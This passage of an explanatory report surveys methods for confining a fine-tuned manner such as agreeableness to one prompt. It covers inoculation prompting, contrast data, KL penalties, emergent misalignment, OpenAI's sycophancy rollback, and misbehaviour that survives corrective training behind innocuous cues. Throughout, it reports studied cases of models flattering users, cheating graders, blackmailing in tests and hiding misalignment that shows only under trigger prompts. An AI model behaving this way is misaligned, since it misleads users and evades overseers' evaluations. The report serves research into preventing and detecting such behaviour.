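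| Support chat | "Your server keeps dropping my requests." | Sympathy, then the error in the user's code |
| Coding help | "Your server keeps dropping my requests." | The error in the user's code |
| Support chat | "50 mg is right, isn't it?" | Thanks for checking, then a clear warning that the dose is too high |
| Medicines | "50 mg is right, isn't it?" | Clear warning that the dose is too high |

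Each message appears once under the support prompt and once under another prompt, because the model can use any difference between the warm and ordinary examples as its cue. If all the warm answers were about invoices, it might learn to be warm about invoices in every feature. The last two rows also teach it that a warm answer can contain a correction.

With 1,000 such messages, the company would have 2,000 training examples. It wouldn't have to write the ordinary answers, because the original model can generate them. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of this by repeating their experiments on goblins and on cheating at coding tasks under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", but mixing in answers that the original model had written without a system prompt. Each cell in the table gives the behaviour's rate under the training prompt, followed by its average rate under other prompts.

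| Model and behaviour | Ordinary fine-tuning | With original answers mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% / 39.4% | 62.7% / 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% / 50.5% | 64.7% / 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, cheating | 69.0% / 69.5% | 85.1% / 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cheating | 87.9% / 87.1% | 86.7% / 25.0% |

The extra answers all came from one setting, which had no system prompt, but the behaviour also became much rarer under other prompts. It stayed about as common under the training prompt, or became more common.

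A small or narrow set of contrast examples may not be enough to keep a behaviour tied to its intended prompt. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model on maths problems in which users proposed only correct answers. The model became better at maths but also more likely to confirm wrong answers, including some about capital cities and medicine. The researchers then mixed in examples in which the assistant corrected users about capital cities, but this alone didn't reliably prevent the sycophancy. To prevent it on the type of maths problem used in training, they needed contrast examples of that type.

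Their task was harder in one respect, because no prompt indicated when the model should be sycophantic. Still, the clinic company shouldn't expect examples of correcting users about invoices to prevent sycophancy about doses. Its contrast data should include examples where the model corrects a wrong dose, preferably one given by an upset or insistent user.

### Asking for the unwanted trait during training

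Sometimes every available example shows both a trait the developer wants and one they don't. A support team's best conversations, for example, might be warm but full of flattery. Inoculation prompting lets the developer train on such examples without rewriting them. During training, the developer adds an instruction to show the unwanted trait, then leaves that instruction out when the model is in use.

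Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first demonstrated this with a toy case, using short maths questions with answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning on these examples taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When every training example instead began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. When the added prompt was about capital letters, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

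The method also worked when the two traits appeared in different examples. After training with half the answers in Spanish and half in French, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added the Spanish prompt to only the Spanish examples, the model reliably answered in French.

The likely explanation is that the prompt leaves training little to change. Suppose the original model answers in Spanish 1% of the time without a prompt asking for it, and 99% of the time with one. If the training examples are in Spanish, the loss for the choice of language is −ln 0.01 = 4.6 without the prompt and −ln 0.99 = 0.01 with it. Training without the prompt therefore pushes the model strongly towards Spanish, while training with it has little effect because the model already does what the examples show. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes this as explaining away, meaning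 that the prompt accounts for the trait, so the model need not learn it as a general tendency.

An experiment with made-up names supports this account. Tan and colleagues first trained a model to write in capitals when the prompt called it Alice and in Spanish when the prompt called it Bob. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculation only after this training. Similarly, a prompt that described insecure code protected a model trained on such code from broader misbehaviour, but a similar-looking prompt that didn't mention the flaw did not.

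This may not be the whole explanation, since training with any fixed prompt can make traits partly depend on that prompt. That would also explain why inoculation sometimes weakens the wanted trait. The Spanish prompt made GPT-4.1 learn capital letters less well. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Wichers and colleagues in which inoculation against playfulness hindered the learning of empathy. A prompt asking for flattery might likewise make the clinic company's model lose some warmth along with the flattery.

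*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that even a prompt that seems harmless can revive the unwanted trait. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that inoculation prompts often failed to bring out harmful behaviour in the original model, perhaps because it refused. By the explanation above, such prompts should protect less well.

### Stratified inoculation

Ordinary inoculation puts the same request on every example, including any that lack the unwanted trait. The model therefore never sees the wanted trait on its own without the request. In September 2026, Dymkiewicz and colleagues proposed stratified inoculation, which combines inoculation with contrast data. It works as follows:

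1. The developer identifies a small set of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. In the main experiments, this was 5% of the data, or about 250 examples.
2. Training repeats each clean example about five times, so that they fill 25% of the training data.
3. The clean examples get varied prompts: general ones such as "Be helpful", unrelated facts, requests for the opposite of the unwanted trait, and instructions to reject the inoculation prompt.
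4. All other examples get the inoculation prompt.

The researchers tested this in six setups with models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how strongly the unwanted trait appeared under prompts that didn't ask for it. Both versions of inoculation used the same clean examples. The last column is for models trained only on clean examples.

| Wanted trait / unwanted trait | Ordinary inoculation | Stratified inoculation | All clean data |
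|---|---|---|---|
| Self-introduction / sycophancy | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| French / capital letters | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Stated confidence / poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Historical context / dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Technical terms / harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Conditional advice / dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

The sycophancy score of 25.3 is close to the 27.8 the model scored under a standard assistant prompt before fine-tuning. Stratified inoculation also kept more of the wanted trait in five of the six setups. The score for French, for example, rose from 52.9 to 71.2. In the sixth setup, the score for technical terms fell from 87.9 to 80.1.

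For sycophancy, leakage fell from 50.8 to 31.3 when the researchers gave the clean examples a single ordinary assistant prompt instead of the inoculation prompt, without repeating the examples. Varied prompts lowered it only slightly further, to 29.8. For capital letters, varying the prompts made a much larger difference, lowering leakage from 28.9 with the single assistant prompt to 9.8. It is hard to know in advance how much variety will help, so the clinic company should vary its contrast prompts too.

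The company might not need inoculation. In the sycophancy setup, training on the 250 clean examples alone gave a leakage score of 23.6, and the models introduced themselves almost as reliably as after stratified inoculation. But a self-introduction is easy to learn, and in the sports setup, models trained on the small clean set gave much less historical context, scoring 40.0 compared with 83.0. A company with a few hundred good support replies could try those alone first, then add the flawed ones if the model hasn't learned enough.

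In the sycophancy setup, models trained with stratified inoculation were 8.4 percentage points worse at following precise formatting and wording instructions than models fine-tuned normally on the same data, but they had slightly better general knowledge.

### Mistakes in sorting the examples

Someone has to decide which support replies are clean, and a friendly reply can be hard to tell from a flattering one. Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately mislabelled examples to see how much such errors would matter. With no mislabelled examples, leakage averaged 22.4 across the six setups.

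| Share mislabelled | Flawed examples treated as clean | Clean examples treated as flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29.7 | 21.7 |
| 25% | 43.8 | 20.9 |
| 50% | 58.9 | 20.1 |

A flawed example in the clean set teaches the model to show the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts, and training repeats that example several times. Mistakenly putting a good example in the set trained under the inoculation prompt does little harm, because it only adds a good answer under that prompt. If reviewers disagree about whether a reply is flattering, the clinic company should keep it out of the clean set.

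These errors were random, but real reviewers might consistently miss one kind of flattery, such as praising a nurse's experience before offering a correction. The model could then learn that kind.

### Passwords and invented words as cues

Dymkiewicz and colleagues also trained models to show the unwanted trait only when the prompt contained the password "dziew". They added "only when dziew is present" to the inoculation prompt for the flawed examples. Many of the clean examples contained wrong passwords, so the model had to learn to distinguish the correct one from the others.

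This is a learned condition, and its results are more relevant to the clinic company than the overall reduction in leakage is. With the inoculation prompt and the right password, the sycophancy score was 75.1. Without the password it was 22.5, and with wrong passwords it was between 22 and 27. But the model didn't follow the condition exactly. The score was 39.6 when the password was in square brackets, and 45.7 when the correct password appeared under an ordinary assistant prompt.

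In the financial-advice experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a session number did little to contain a trained behaviour. A password worked better, possibly because the training data included wrong passwords. If the clinic company wants "channel 4" to turn on agreeableness, it should also train the model on ordinary answers labelled channels 1, 2 and 3.

A cue could also be a word that users can't type. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, added a new token to a model's vocabulary, trained it to represent an unwanted trait, and used it as the inoculation prompt. They removed the token before deploying the model. When given an English inoculation prompt about dangerous sports advice, Qwen3.6-27B gave misaligned answers 32% of the time after stratified inoculation, but 0.1% after training with the token.

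The clinic company could adapt this method by keeping the token and having its software insert it only in the support chat. The software would then control whether the model sees the cue it learned in training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that behaviour tied to such a token depended more on the token itself than on its meaning in the prompt. The token might therefore be a more reliable cue than a sentence that someone could reword.

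However, the token didn't work for sycophancy. Africa and Holmes measured how often two models confirmed wrong answers to maths problems when the prompt didn't ask them to agree. The rate in Qwen was 29.8% after ordinary fine-tuning, 17.7% after stratified inoculation and 27.4% with the token. In OLMo-3.1-32B the rates were 14.9%, 14.7% and 18.1%, so neither method helped. The large improvement in sycophancy that Dymkiewicz and colleagues found evidently doesn't carry over to every model and task.

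### Preserving the default persona

Instead of adding examples of ordinary behaviour, a developer can penalise the model for departing from it. Zhao and colleagues call their version persona-preserving regularisation. It follows from their Persona Hierarchy Model, in which behaviour spreads when training changes the default persona. The loss has two parts:

loss = task loss + average of D(original ‖ new)

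The task loss teaches the new behaviour under the training prompt. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model's answers and the new model's answers, both without a system prompt. For a choice between several answers, it is

D = sum of p × ln(p / q)

where p is the original model's probability for an answer and q is the new model's.

Suppose the original model corrects a wrong dose 90% of the time and accepts it 10% of the time. If training changes this to 50% each, D = 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.37. If the probabilities stay the same, D is zero. The penalty doesn't apply under the support prompt, so training can still change the model's behaviour there.

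In the goblin and cheating experiments, the penalty worked about as well as mixing in the original model's answers. Under other prompts, it reduced goblin mentions to 4.5% in Qwen and 6.1% in Llama, and cheating to 10.7% in Qwen and 24.5% in Llama. The similar results make sense because both methods use the original model's behaviour as the target. The penalty uses the original model's full set of probabilities instead of a sample of its answers, but the developer has to run the original model during training or store its outputs.

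For reinforcement learning, Zhao and colleagues reversed the direction of the divergence and gave it a weight of 0.05:

loss = reinforcement learning loss + 0.05 × average of D(new ‖ original)

This version heavily penalises answers that the original model would almost never give. The test used the programming problems with a flawed grader and four prompt settings: the training prompt, no system prompt, a general assistant prompt and one that forbade cheating. The table gives the average accuracy and the range of cheating rates across the four settings.

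| Training method | Accuracy | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 42–55% |
| Standard KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 23–45% |
| Persona-preserving regularisation | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

The standard penalty applies under the training prompt, so it prevented most of the useful learning as well as the cheating. The persona-preserving penalty kept the gain in accuracy.

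This is an impressive way to prevent cheating, but the cheating disappeared even under its training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made cheating rare everywhere, so the model had few chances to discover it and earn a reward. In the same way, if a company used reinforcement learning to teach the model a manner it rarely shows, for use in a support chat, the penalty might stop that manner from appearing even there. Agreeableness would be less at risk because assistants already show plenty of it.

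### Which safeguards allow a narrow change?

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several safeguards on the same task. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of models trained on harmful answers in one subject to become harmful in others. The researchers measured whether each safeguard prevented this broad change and whether it still let the model learn the narrow one, as a good safeguard for this purpose should do both.

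They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. Here, they applied the KL penalty to the training examples. Another penalty, LDIFS, kept the model's activations close to their original values. Preventative steering added an "evil" vector only during training. For mixed-in data, they added 5% ordinary instruction-following examples. The table shows averages over the four subjects.

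| Safeguard | Harmful on general questions | Harmful on the trained subject | Incoherent on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Distance between activations (LDIFS) | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Mixed-in data, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
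| Mixed-in data, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

Only mixed-in data blocked nearly all of the broad change while leaving the narrow one intact. The KL penalty and preventative steering also blocked the broad change, but the KL penalty blocked about half of the narrow change and steering blocked about a third. Limiting the distance between activations did almost nothing. However, the models trained with mixed-in data wrote many more incoherent answers than those trained with the KL penalty or steering, which would rule out the mixed-in data models for most products.

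To select the examples, the researchers trained other models to be harmful in different subjects. They then picked ordinary answers that were much less likely to come from these models than from the original model, and discarded refusals. The clinic company could try something similar by training an over-agreeable model and choosing contrast examples that it would be unlikely to write.

The safeguards also differed in how well models learned harmless tasks. A model trained with the KL penalty learned to answer questions in Faroese, but couldn't learn arithmetic in which the symbols had new meanings. It scored 0% on a version of the arithmetic where ordinary fine-tuning reached 30%. In reinforcement learning on maths, accuracy with preventative steering was 66.0%, no better than before training, but it reached 91.3% when 5% ordinary data was mixed in instead.

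Mixing in data worked well here, whereas Azarbal and colleagues found a KL penalty more effective than mixing. They applied the penalty to separate examples of good behaviour, as Zhao and colleagues did, rather than to the task examples. They also had only about 300 such examples in their medical experiment, and a larger, more varied set worked better. Where the penalty applies and how varied the examples are may matter more than the choice between a penalty and extra data.

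Another approach is to make the model's activations for training requests less similar to its activations for other requests. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that this reduced unintended transfer.

### Separating warmth from flattery

Tying a manner to the support prompt doesn't remove flattery from the support chat. To remove it, the company has to separate the flattery from the manner, even though both appear in the same replies. One option is inoculation, which adds a request for flattery to the training prompts. Several proposals replace that request with a change inside the model.

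An inoculation adapter works like preventative steering, except that an adapter rather than a vector supplies the unwanted trait. The developer freezes this adapter while training a second one on the flawed examples, then removes the first. In the sports-advice test by Africa and Holmes, however, this method also removed the wanted trait.

Gradient routing instead sends what the model learns from flagged examples into separate weights, which the developer later deletes. In the same test it leaked less than the inoculation methods, but two of the three models lost more of the wanted trait.

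Another idea is to freeze an adapter that brings out one trait, then train the model's own weights so that the model's other traits stay normal while the adapter is attached. In early tests on small models, this weakened the link between narrow and broad misbehaviour but didn't remove it. No one yet knows whether any of these methods can separate warmth from flattery.

### From suppressing a trait to confining one

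The experiments on stratified inoculation were meant to produce a model that showed the wanted trait under every prompt and the unwanted trait under none. The clinic company wants agreeableness under one prompt only, so the better comparison is the unwanted trait, which remained available under its training prompt. After stratified inoculation, the score for capital letters, the unwanted trait, was 90.6 under the inoculation prompt and averaged 5.2 under prompts that didn't ask for them.

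The training confined the behaviour strongly, but the inoculation prompt explicitly asked for capitals. A company whose support prompt already produces the right manner has little need to train it in. The behaviour was also closely tied to the prompt's wording, and the score was only 14.0 under other requests for capital letters. If the clinic company trained agreeableness this way and someone later rewrote the support prompt, much of the new manner might disappear.

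The goblin experiments come closer to what the company needs, because "You are a helpful assistant" contains no request for goblins. But goblins are easy to separate from ordinary behaviour, and Zhao and colleagues didn't test their penalty on sycophancy, which had leaked more than goblins under the Nerdy sentence.

Shi and colleagues tried to confine warmth to certain subjects rather than to a prompt. They rewrote their set of ChatGPT conversations so that the tone varied with the subject. The resulting models were again more honest under pressure than the uniformly warm ones, but they didn't stay warm where they should have. On a test of replies to people seeking counselling, Llama scored 3.47 before training, 4.28 after uniformly warm training and 3.36 after training with varied tones. The other two models also ended up below their starting scores. Emotional conversations may have been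 too rare in the data for the models to learn when to be warm. The clinic company should therefore include enough warm examples alongside its contrast data, and check both that the support chat has become warmer and that the other features haven't changed.

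## Can a tuned behaviour be removed later?

A developer can reliably remove a tuned behaviour by no longer applying the prompt, steering vector or adapter that causes it, or by going back to weights saved before the change. Training the behaviour away is less reliable. It usually makes the behaviour much rarer in ordinary tests, but some of it can reappear when a prompt resembles the original training data. Most of the evidence concerns harmful behaviour, and there seems to be little on traits such as warmth.

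### What each kind of reversal guarantees

Suppose the clinic company decides after six months that its support assistant is too agreeable. Its options depend on how it made the change.

| Way to undo the change | What it guarantees | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Stop applying the prompt, vector or adapter | New conversations run on the same text and weights as before | Replies in old chats, stored memories and training data |
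| Restore an earlier copy of the weights | The model is exactly as it was when the company saved the copy | The same replies, plus any trait the model already had |
| Train the behaviour away | Nothing beyond the prompts the company tests | Behaviour that appears only under other prompts |

Restoring old weights leaves the rest of the system as it was, so if engineers rewrote the support prompt to suit the newer model, they would need to bring back the old prompt too. A company that rents its model also depends on the provider to keep the earlier version available.

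Corrective training lets the company keep what the model has learned since the change, which going back to old weights would not, but it can fail, as the two-weight goblin example shows. Let the agreeableness score be u + cp, where p is 1 under the support prompt and 0 elsewhere. Fine-tuning under the support prompt has left both u and c at 2, so the model scores 4 in the support chat and 2 in other features. The company now trains it on ordinary answers without the support prompt until the score there is 0. Since p is 0 in all these examples, training changes only u. The support chat still scores 2, which doesn't appear in tests without the support prompt because they all give 0.

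Correcting the model only under the support prompt can also make it less agreeable in other features than it was before any tuning. If earlier training had confined the change perfectly, with u at 0 and c at 4, bringing the support score down to 0 would lower each weight by 2, and other features would then score −2. Corrective examples from both settings would avoid both errors.

### How OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update

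In April 2025, OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, because an update had made it too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

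The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published earlier that week, gives a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

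None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision.

Restoring the old version of GPT-4o removed the whole update, presumably including any improvements in memory or knowledge of recent events, but it may not have removed all of the model's sycophancy. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced but published no measurement of this, and its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while. The company had also released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024, and going back one version undid only the latest update. The sycophantic replies also stayed in users' existing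 chats.

### Behaviour that corrective training leaves behind

*Conditional misalignment*, by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, tested whether ordinary training data can repair a model that has learned to misbehave. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on answers that contained insecure code but didn't warn about it. This causes emergent misalignment, in which harmful behaviour spreads to unrelated subjects. They then trained the models on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary, helpful chat answers.

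The researchers asked the model eight questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly. They asked each one 100 times without a system prompt and 100 times with one that told the model to put its answer in a Python template. After training on 10,000 ordinary examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers without the system prompt, and it was about as truthful as the original model on TruthfulQA. With the system prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it.

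The 0.41% represents only about ten of 2,400 answers across three training runs, so the exact ratio is uncertain. However, the researchers found the same pattern in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and again when they took the ordinary examples from a different dataset. Corrective training therefore removed nearly all of the misbehaviour, but a standard test would miss most of what remained.

Much more misalignment remained when the researchers mixed insecure code and ordinary answers in a single round of training. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers under the coding prompt.

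| Share of insecure code in the training data | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the coding prompt, the rate never exceeded 0.4% for GPT-4o or 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. A company that ran only the standard questions would have thought both models were safe.

The mixed data may have worked like the contrast data that developers use to confine a behaviour on purpose. The training data had bad behaviour in code and good behaviour in chat, so the model could learn to tell the two settings apart. Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish or seafood and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user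 mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were when a user asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

With the right cue, the models went beyond bad recipes and showed the same broad misbehaviour as models trained without corrective data, including harmful advice and extreme views. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, and that ordinary data mainly corrects the general ones. In the two-weight example, this would mean reducing u while leaving much of c.

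They also describe a similar result by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in a more realistic setting. Those researchers trained models with reinforcement learning, and the models learned to cheat at their tasks and became more broadly misaligned. The researchers then gave the models safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks instead of just answering questions.

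The clinic company could make a similar mistake if it found flattery in every feature but corrected it using only support conversations. The support chat might then pass every test while the coding assistant still praised bad code. Corrective examples should come from all the features where the behaviour appears, especially those that resemble the original training data.

### Harmless prompts can act as cues

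Leftover behaviour is hard to test for because the cue can be an ordinary phrase. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on a mixture of bad security advice and ordinary answers. The model seemed fine until they added a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner, which made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions more often. In another test, they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. It behaved well on standard questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o hardly changed in the same test, giving misaligned answers 0.3% of the time.

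Inoculation prompting can also create cues that trigger misaligned behaviour. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. After training, even a prompt describing a direct, honest assistant led to misaligned answers. The same prompt did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

A cue that brings the behaviour back can even mean the opposite of the inoculation prompt. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The Hitler answers all came with an unusual formatting instruction. Without inoculation, the trained model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when that instruction was present. When the researchers repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character",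 the behaviour almost disappeared in nine of ten runs tested without a system prompt. But with the inoculation prompt, the model identified as Hitler nearly every time, and it often did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

Inoculation does not explain every result of this kind. A prompt to be funny when roleplaying also brought out the Hitler persona, at rates from 0% to 90% in different runs, but it had raised the rate to 69% even without inoculation. The wording of the inoculation prompt mattered. When the researchers used one about answering personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might, only that prompt and close paraphrases brought out the persona. Removing "well-known" prevented the effect.

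If the clinic company had used a request for flattery as its inoculation prompt, it couldn't assume that "Do not flatter the customer" would be a safe instruction later. The model might respond to the words the two prompts share instead of to the instruction's meaning. Stratified inoculation may reduce this risk, because its clean examples include prompts that reject the unwanted trait.

Training a model on its own answers can also reduce the misalignment that an inoculation prompt later triggers. Dubiński and colleagues used inoculation while training GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. The inoculation prompt later produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time when the model had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. After the model was trained on its own answers, prompts similar or opposite to the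 inoculation prompt had no effect. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including the reasoning behind each answer in the training data lowered the rate of misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%, although part of this drop came from a change in format.

### Choosing the corrective examples

Corrective examples work better when they cover the subject in which the model learned to misbehave. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) took copies of Qwen2.5-14B that had been trained on a mixture of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, and briefly trained each on 1,712 more examples of one of three kinds. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to general questions, and the approximate quality of their medical answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

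| Further training | Misaligned answers | Medical quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 22 |
| Ordinary chat | 14.9% | 60 |
| Correct answers to other medical questions | 2.5% | 73 |
| Correct answers to the same medical questions | 2.4% | 75 |

Before any of this training, the model scored 85.5 for medical quality, so even the best repair didn't fully restore it. The repair did work without the original questions, which is useful if a developer no longer has the training data. Epifano didn't test whether medical cues would bring back the misaligned answers, or whether the repair would last through further training.

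An apparent repair can also depend on superficial features of the examples. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to repair the model, and it stayed well behaved during the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice made the model misbehave again.

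The clinic company could therefore rewrite old flattering replies as honest ones of about the same length. If every corrected reply were shorter, the model might learn to be brief rather than to disagree.

### Does warmth persist in the same way?

It is unclear whether warmth survives corrective training the way misalignment does. Research on this question mostly uses insecure code and bad advice, and little of it seems to test a pleasant trait directly. A useful experiment would be to train a model to be warm under a support prompt, train it further on plain answers from other settings, and then test whether it is still warm under prompts that resemble the original one.

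A harmless character trained into a model can persist even when earlier text in the conversation contradicts it. *Open Character Training* used a model without the character training to write the first reply and a character-trained model to write the second, after the user said "Tell me more". The second reply was usually in the trained character, even though the first was not. *EduPersona* (2025) tested adapters that imitated different kinds of student in a ten-turn English lesson. The models kept their personas after the prompts describing them were removed. Neither result shows what would happen if a developer retrained the weights to reverse the behaviour.

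If a model learns separate general and context-specific tendencies, it could do so for harmless traits as well as harmful ones. A warm manner tied to a support prompt could therefore survive corrections made without that prompt. However, a model's earlier training may make some traits easier to remove than others. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misaligned models recovered fully when they learned from an aligned model's answers, while well-behaved models that learned from a misaligned one picked up only part of its misalignment. The paper suggests that the models' original safety training caused this difference. Original training also tends to make assistants agreeable, so it might make misalignment easier to remove but excess warmth harder.

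Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, come closest to testing benign traits over time. To study whether traits pass from one model to the next through its answers, they trained a model to show one of seven traits, including sycophancy and a mystical, effusive tone they called "bliss". They used its answers to train a fresh copy of the original model, then used that copy's answers to train another, and so on.

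The traits mostly faded or stayed at about the same level, though with enough examples, bliss persisted for at least 20 rounds. When a trait grew, small changes in the amount of data often stopped the growth, and the stronger trait usually made the text less coherent. One very "lucky" model, for example, ended up writing mostly emojis. These results show that a benign trait can outlast the model that first learned it, which is different from surviving corrective training.

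### How a retired feature can affect the next model

If a company removes a feature but trains a new model on the feature's old answers, the new model may learn the same behaviour, as OpenAI found when GPT-5.5 kept mentioning goblins. The clinic company could face the same problem if it switched off its agreeable support chat but trained a replacement on the old transcripts.

Deleting training examples that show an unwanted trait may not be enough to remove it. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) describes an attempt to find out how Gemini 3 Flash acquired three unwanted traits. One was date confusion, in which the model doubted that the year was 2026. Another was resorting to blackmail in a highly artificial test.

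The researchers trained the underlying model on 10,000 prompts, using answers from different "teacher" models. Date confusion and blackmail appeared when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from the models that had originally answered those prompts. Deleting the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date had almost no effect on date confusion, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with another model's removed it. The researchers found the same for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to roleplay.

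The third trait was a tendency to express negative emotions when users repeatedly said the model was wrong. It depended less on which model wrote the answers, so replacing them wouldn't always work. The results are preliminary, but they suggest why deletion can fail. Deleting the answers about dates leaves the model with no examples of how to behave in that situation, so it may infer this from Gemini's other answers, whereas replacement answers provide examples.

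Epifano found a similar difference between deleting and correcting bad medical advice before training. The table shows how often the resulting models gave misaligned answers to general questions.

| Share of bad advice changed | Deleted | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Rewording the bad advice without correcting it didn't clearly help, so the content of the new answers seems to matter. The clinic company would probably do better to rewrite flattering support replies without the flattery than to delete them.

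A model can acquire some traits from another model's output even when that output seems unrelated to them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a model with a particular trait, such as a preference for owls, generate only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers acquired the trait. Anthropic reports that this still happened after rigorous filtering, and that language models asked to find the hidden traits in the data couldn't do so reliably.

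The effect occurs when both models start from the same weights, so it doesn't explain the Gemini results, where the teacher and student models had different starting weights. Nature Asia notes that the researchers chose simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees. No one yet knows whether a complex disposition such as agreeableness can spread this way.

If the clinic company trains a replacement on old support replies, starting from the original model should make agreeableness less likely to grow with each version. Roe and colleagues tested this with preference training. Some traits grew steadily stronger when each round continued from the previous round's weights and used that model's answers as the preferred ones, but this growth mostly disappeared when each round restarted from the original model. The replacement could still learn agreeableness from the old replies, so the company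 would need to correct those too.

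## How should a team choose a method and test that the change stayed in place?

A team should usually start with a system prompt, and move to an adapter or a steering vector only if the prompt's effect is too weak or fades too soon. To check that the change stayed in place, the team should score several traits in every feature before and after the change, and compare the results with those from a version tuned on neutral data. Researchers' direct comparisons of these methods help with the choice, but they don't test whether a change spreads from one feature of a product to another.

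### Three methods side by side

*Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (Handa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests ways to raise each Big Five trait in two small models. In one method, the researchers put examples of all five traits in the prompt and told the model to adopt one trait. In the others, they trained an adapter for the trait or added a steering vector. A classifier scored the replies for the trait from 0 to 1. The researchers also measured accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants. The table shows how the trait score and accuracy changed when they raised agreeableness, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

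| Model and method | Agreeableness | MMLU | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, examples in the prompt | +0.50 | −7 | +9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, adapter | +0.97 | −13 | −8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, steering vector | +0.44 | −45 | −6 |
| Llama-3-8B, examples in the prompt | +0.32 | −1 | −4 |
| Llama-3-8B, adapter | +0.95 | −3 | 0 |

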